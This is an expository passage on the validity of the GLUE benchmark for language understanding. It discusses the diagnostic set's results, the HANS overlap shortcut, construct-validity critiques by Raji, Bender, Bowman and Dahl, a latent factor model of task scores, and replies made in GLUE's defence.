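GLUE's diagnostic set has no training data. Participants use their MNLI systems to label the examples, and the website scores the labels with a three-class version of the Matthews correlation coefficient. The best of the first GLUE systems scored 0.28, compared with 0.80 for people.

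The system with the highest GLUE average, 70.0, scored only 0.22 on the diagnostic set. The highest diagnostic score came from a version of the same network with a separate copy trained for each task, which averaged 66.5 on GLUE. This is partly because the diagnostic set tests only the MNLI classifier, and the separately trained network was better at MNLI.

The examples are tagged with the phenomena they involve, so the results show which phenomena the systems handled badly. Most systems did well on sentences with "all" or "every", scoring up to 0.85, though Wang and colleagues suspected that the word alone often indicated the answer. Double negation was much harder, and many systems scored around zero.

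The most informative failures occur in what semanticists call downward monotone contexts. Leaving out a detail usually keeps a sentence true, so "I bought a red car" entails "I bought a car". Negation reverses this, so "I didn't buy a car" entails "I didn't buy a red car". The systems detected that one sentence had fewer words but predicted entailment in the wrong direction. Several scored below zero, which is worse than guessing. HANS later tested this overlap shortcut on a larger scale, and Wang and colleagues had already connected it to earlier work by McCoy and Linzen.

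The results for individual phenomena are rough. On restrictivity, which often depends on what a word like "all" applies to, eight of the 17 systems score exactly −0.15, so either the category must be small or their outputs must be nearly the same.

The diagnostic set remained useful as the average GLUE score rose because it showed a gap between systems and people that the average did not show. When systems passed the human average in 2019, the best of them still scored only about half as high as people on the diagnostic set.

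### Can nine tasks stand for a general ability?

Even if all nine datasets were free of shortcuts, the average would be evidence of general understanding only if the nine tasks represented that ability. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. They have long faced the same problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly.

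Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no fixed set of tasks can represent general ability, and they use GLUE as one of their main examples. Any benchmark is a limited set of questions that particular people collected for some purpose. General understanding has no agreed list of contents to sample fairly, so the choice of tasks depends on what is available. A good score therefore supports claims only about those tasks. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world in a few labelled rooms.

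GLUE uses existing datasets. Seven of its nine tasks compare two short texts, and none involves conversation, long documents or writing. "General" in its name refers to a variety of tasks and genres, but readers can easily take it to mean more.

Still, the argument does not fully support its conclusion. A driving test covers only a few streets, but it is useful if people who pass it drive more safely elsewhere. A short list of tasks could likewise be a good guide to a broad ability, if someone checked that it predicted performance outside the test. Raji and colleagues are right that whoever makes the general claim has to show this. HANS and GLUE-X both checked it, and GLUE scores were a poor guide to performance on each.

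Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, aim lower and ask what would make a benchmark sound for a single task. Samuel Bowman helped to create both GLUE and CoLA. They propose four criteria:

- A system that does well on the benchmark should do well on the same task elsewhere. HANS shows that MNLI fails this.
- The labels should be accurate and unambiguous. Linguistics students disagreed with about one CoLA label in eight, and many SST-2 labels are debatable.
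- The test set should be large enough to detect the improvements that researchers care about. Most of GLUE's were too small by 2020.
- The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward them. Nothing in the GLUE average measures these.

Bowman and Dahl also warn against replacing ordinary test sets with examples chosen to defeat current systems. Such a set guarantees low scores but may leave out most of what the task involves. HANS has a similar limit. It shows that BERT followed a bad rule, but a score of 10% on sentences from a handful of templates doesn't measure how often BERT would be wrong about ordinary text.

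*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for large language models, describes several kinds of evidence for testing construct validity. Content validity requires the tasks to cover all the important aspects of the ability. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less with tests of different abilities.

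*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) turns the last two into statistics with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, the score of system i on task j is

score = λ_j × f_i + e_ij

where f_i is the system's ability, λ_j is how strongly the task depends on that ability, and e_ij is everything else, such as shortcuts, bad labels and luck. If one general ability lies behind all the tasks, every λ is positive, and systems that do better on one task should tend to do better on every other.

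GLUE's first results show no sign of a strong general ability that raises scores on both CoLA and STS-B, the sentence similarity task. Across the 17 systems, CoLA scores have a correlation of 0.81 with SST-2 scores but −0.27 with STS-B scores. With so few systems, several of them variants of one another, a weak positive relationship between CoLA and STS-B is still possible.

CoLA and SST-2 scores are highly correlated, even though judging grammar and judging sentiment are different skills and the shuffling experiments show that systems use very different information for them. The scores rise together largely because the systems with ELMo word vectors did well on both tasks, so the correlation is weak evidence of a shared skill. Later systems improved on nearly everything at once as pretraining grew, so a factor model would probably find a single strong factor in their scores, which might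 be understanding or just the amount of pretraining.

### Replies on GLUE's behalf

GLUE's defenders can point to its practical results. The benchmark includes small datasets to reward systems that use knowledge learned from other data, and the top-scoring systems gained that knowledge through pretraining. BERT and its successors then proved useful for many tasks outside GLUE. If tricks alone were enough to score well, the benchmark would have been unlikely to favor such a widely useful method.

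That is a good argument for using GLUE to guide research, but it does not show that a high score means understanding. Sinha and colleagues' shuffled model also gained most of the benefit of pretraining. If it had existed before BERT, it would have scored far above the GLUE team's first systems, even though it could barely match a verb to its subject before fine-tuning.

Another reply is that ignoring word order is not always a failure to understand. People can also understand jumbled sentences, especially when only one reading makes sense. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to find the most likely order for a sentence's words, and found that the words in GLUE's sentences can rarely be rearranged into a sentence with a substantially different meaning. A reader can usually infer the meaning from the words alone. This weakens the criticism of the models,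 but it confirms that most GLUE tasks do not test whether a system can use word order when it matters, as it does in the example of the judge and the actor.

Wang and colleagues also claimed less for GLUE than many readers assumed. They wrote that they did not expect scores on the diagnostic set to reflect overall performance. They recommended using the set to compare systems, not categories, and described it as a tool for analysing errors, "not as a benchmark". Critics likewise cannot read a diagnostic score of 0.28 as the share of English that a system understood. Wang and colleagues were less explicit about what the main average could show, and the benchmark's name encouraged readers to interpret that average broadly.

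The most important reply is that most of the failures above come from models of 2018 to 2021. McCoy and colleagues' own results suggest that BERT failed more because of its training data than because of any limit on what it could learn. Current models are far larger and usually work from instructions. A model that has never been fine-tuned on MNLI has had less opportunity to learn the habits of the workers who wrote MNLI's examples, so there is no reason to assume that it follows the overlap rule.

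More recent models also show a different kind of weakness. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested language models on fixed expressions with scrambled characters. The models often explained correctly what an expression meant but failed to restore its exact order, which people can often do. They seem to have grasped the meaning but not the form, whereas the SST-2 models could get the right label from a single word.

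Researchers would need new tests to show that a current model does not share BERT's faults. Copies of HANS have been online since 2019, so a model that answers its questions correctly may have been pretrained on the templates, or even the labels.
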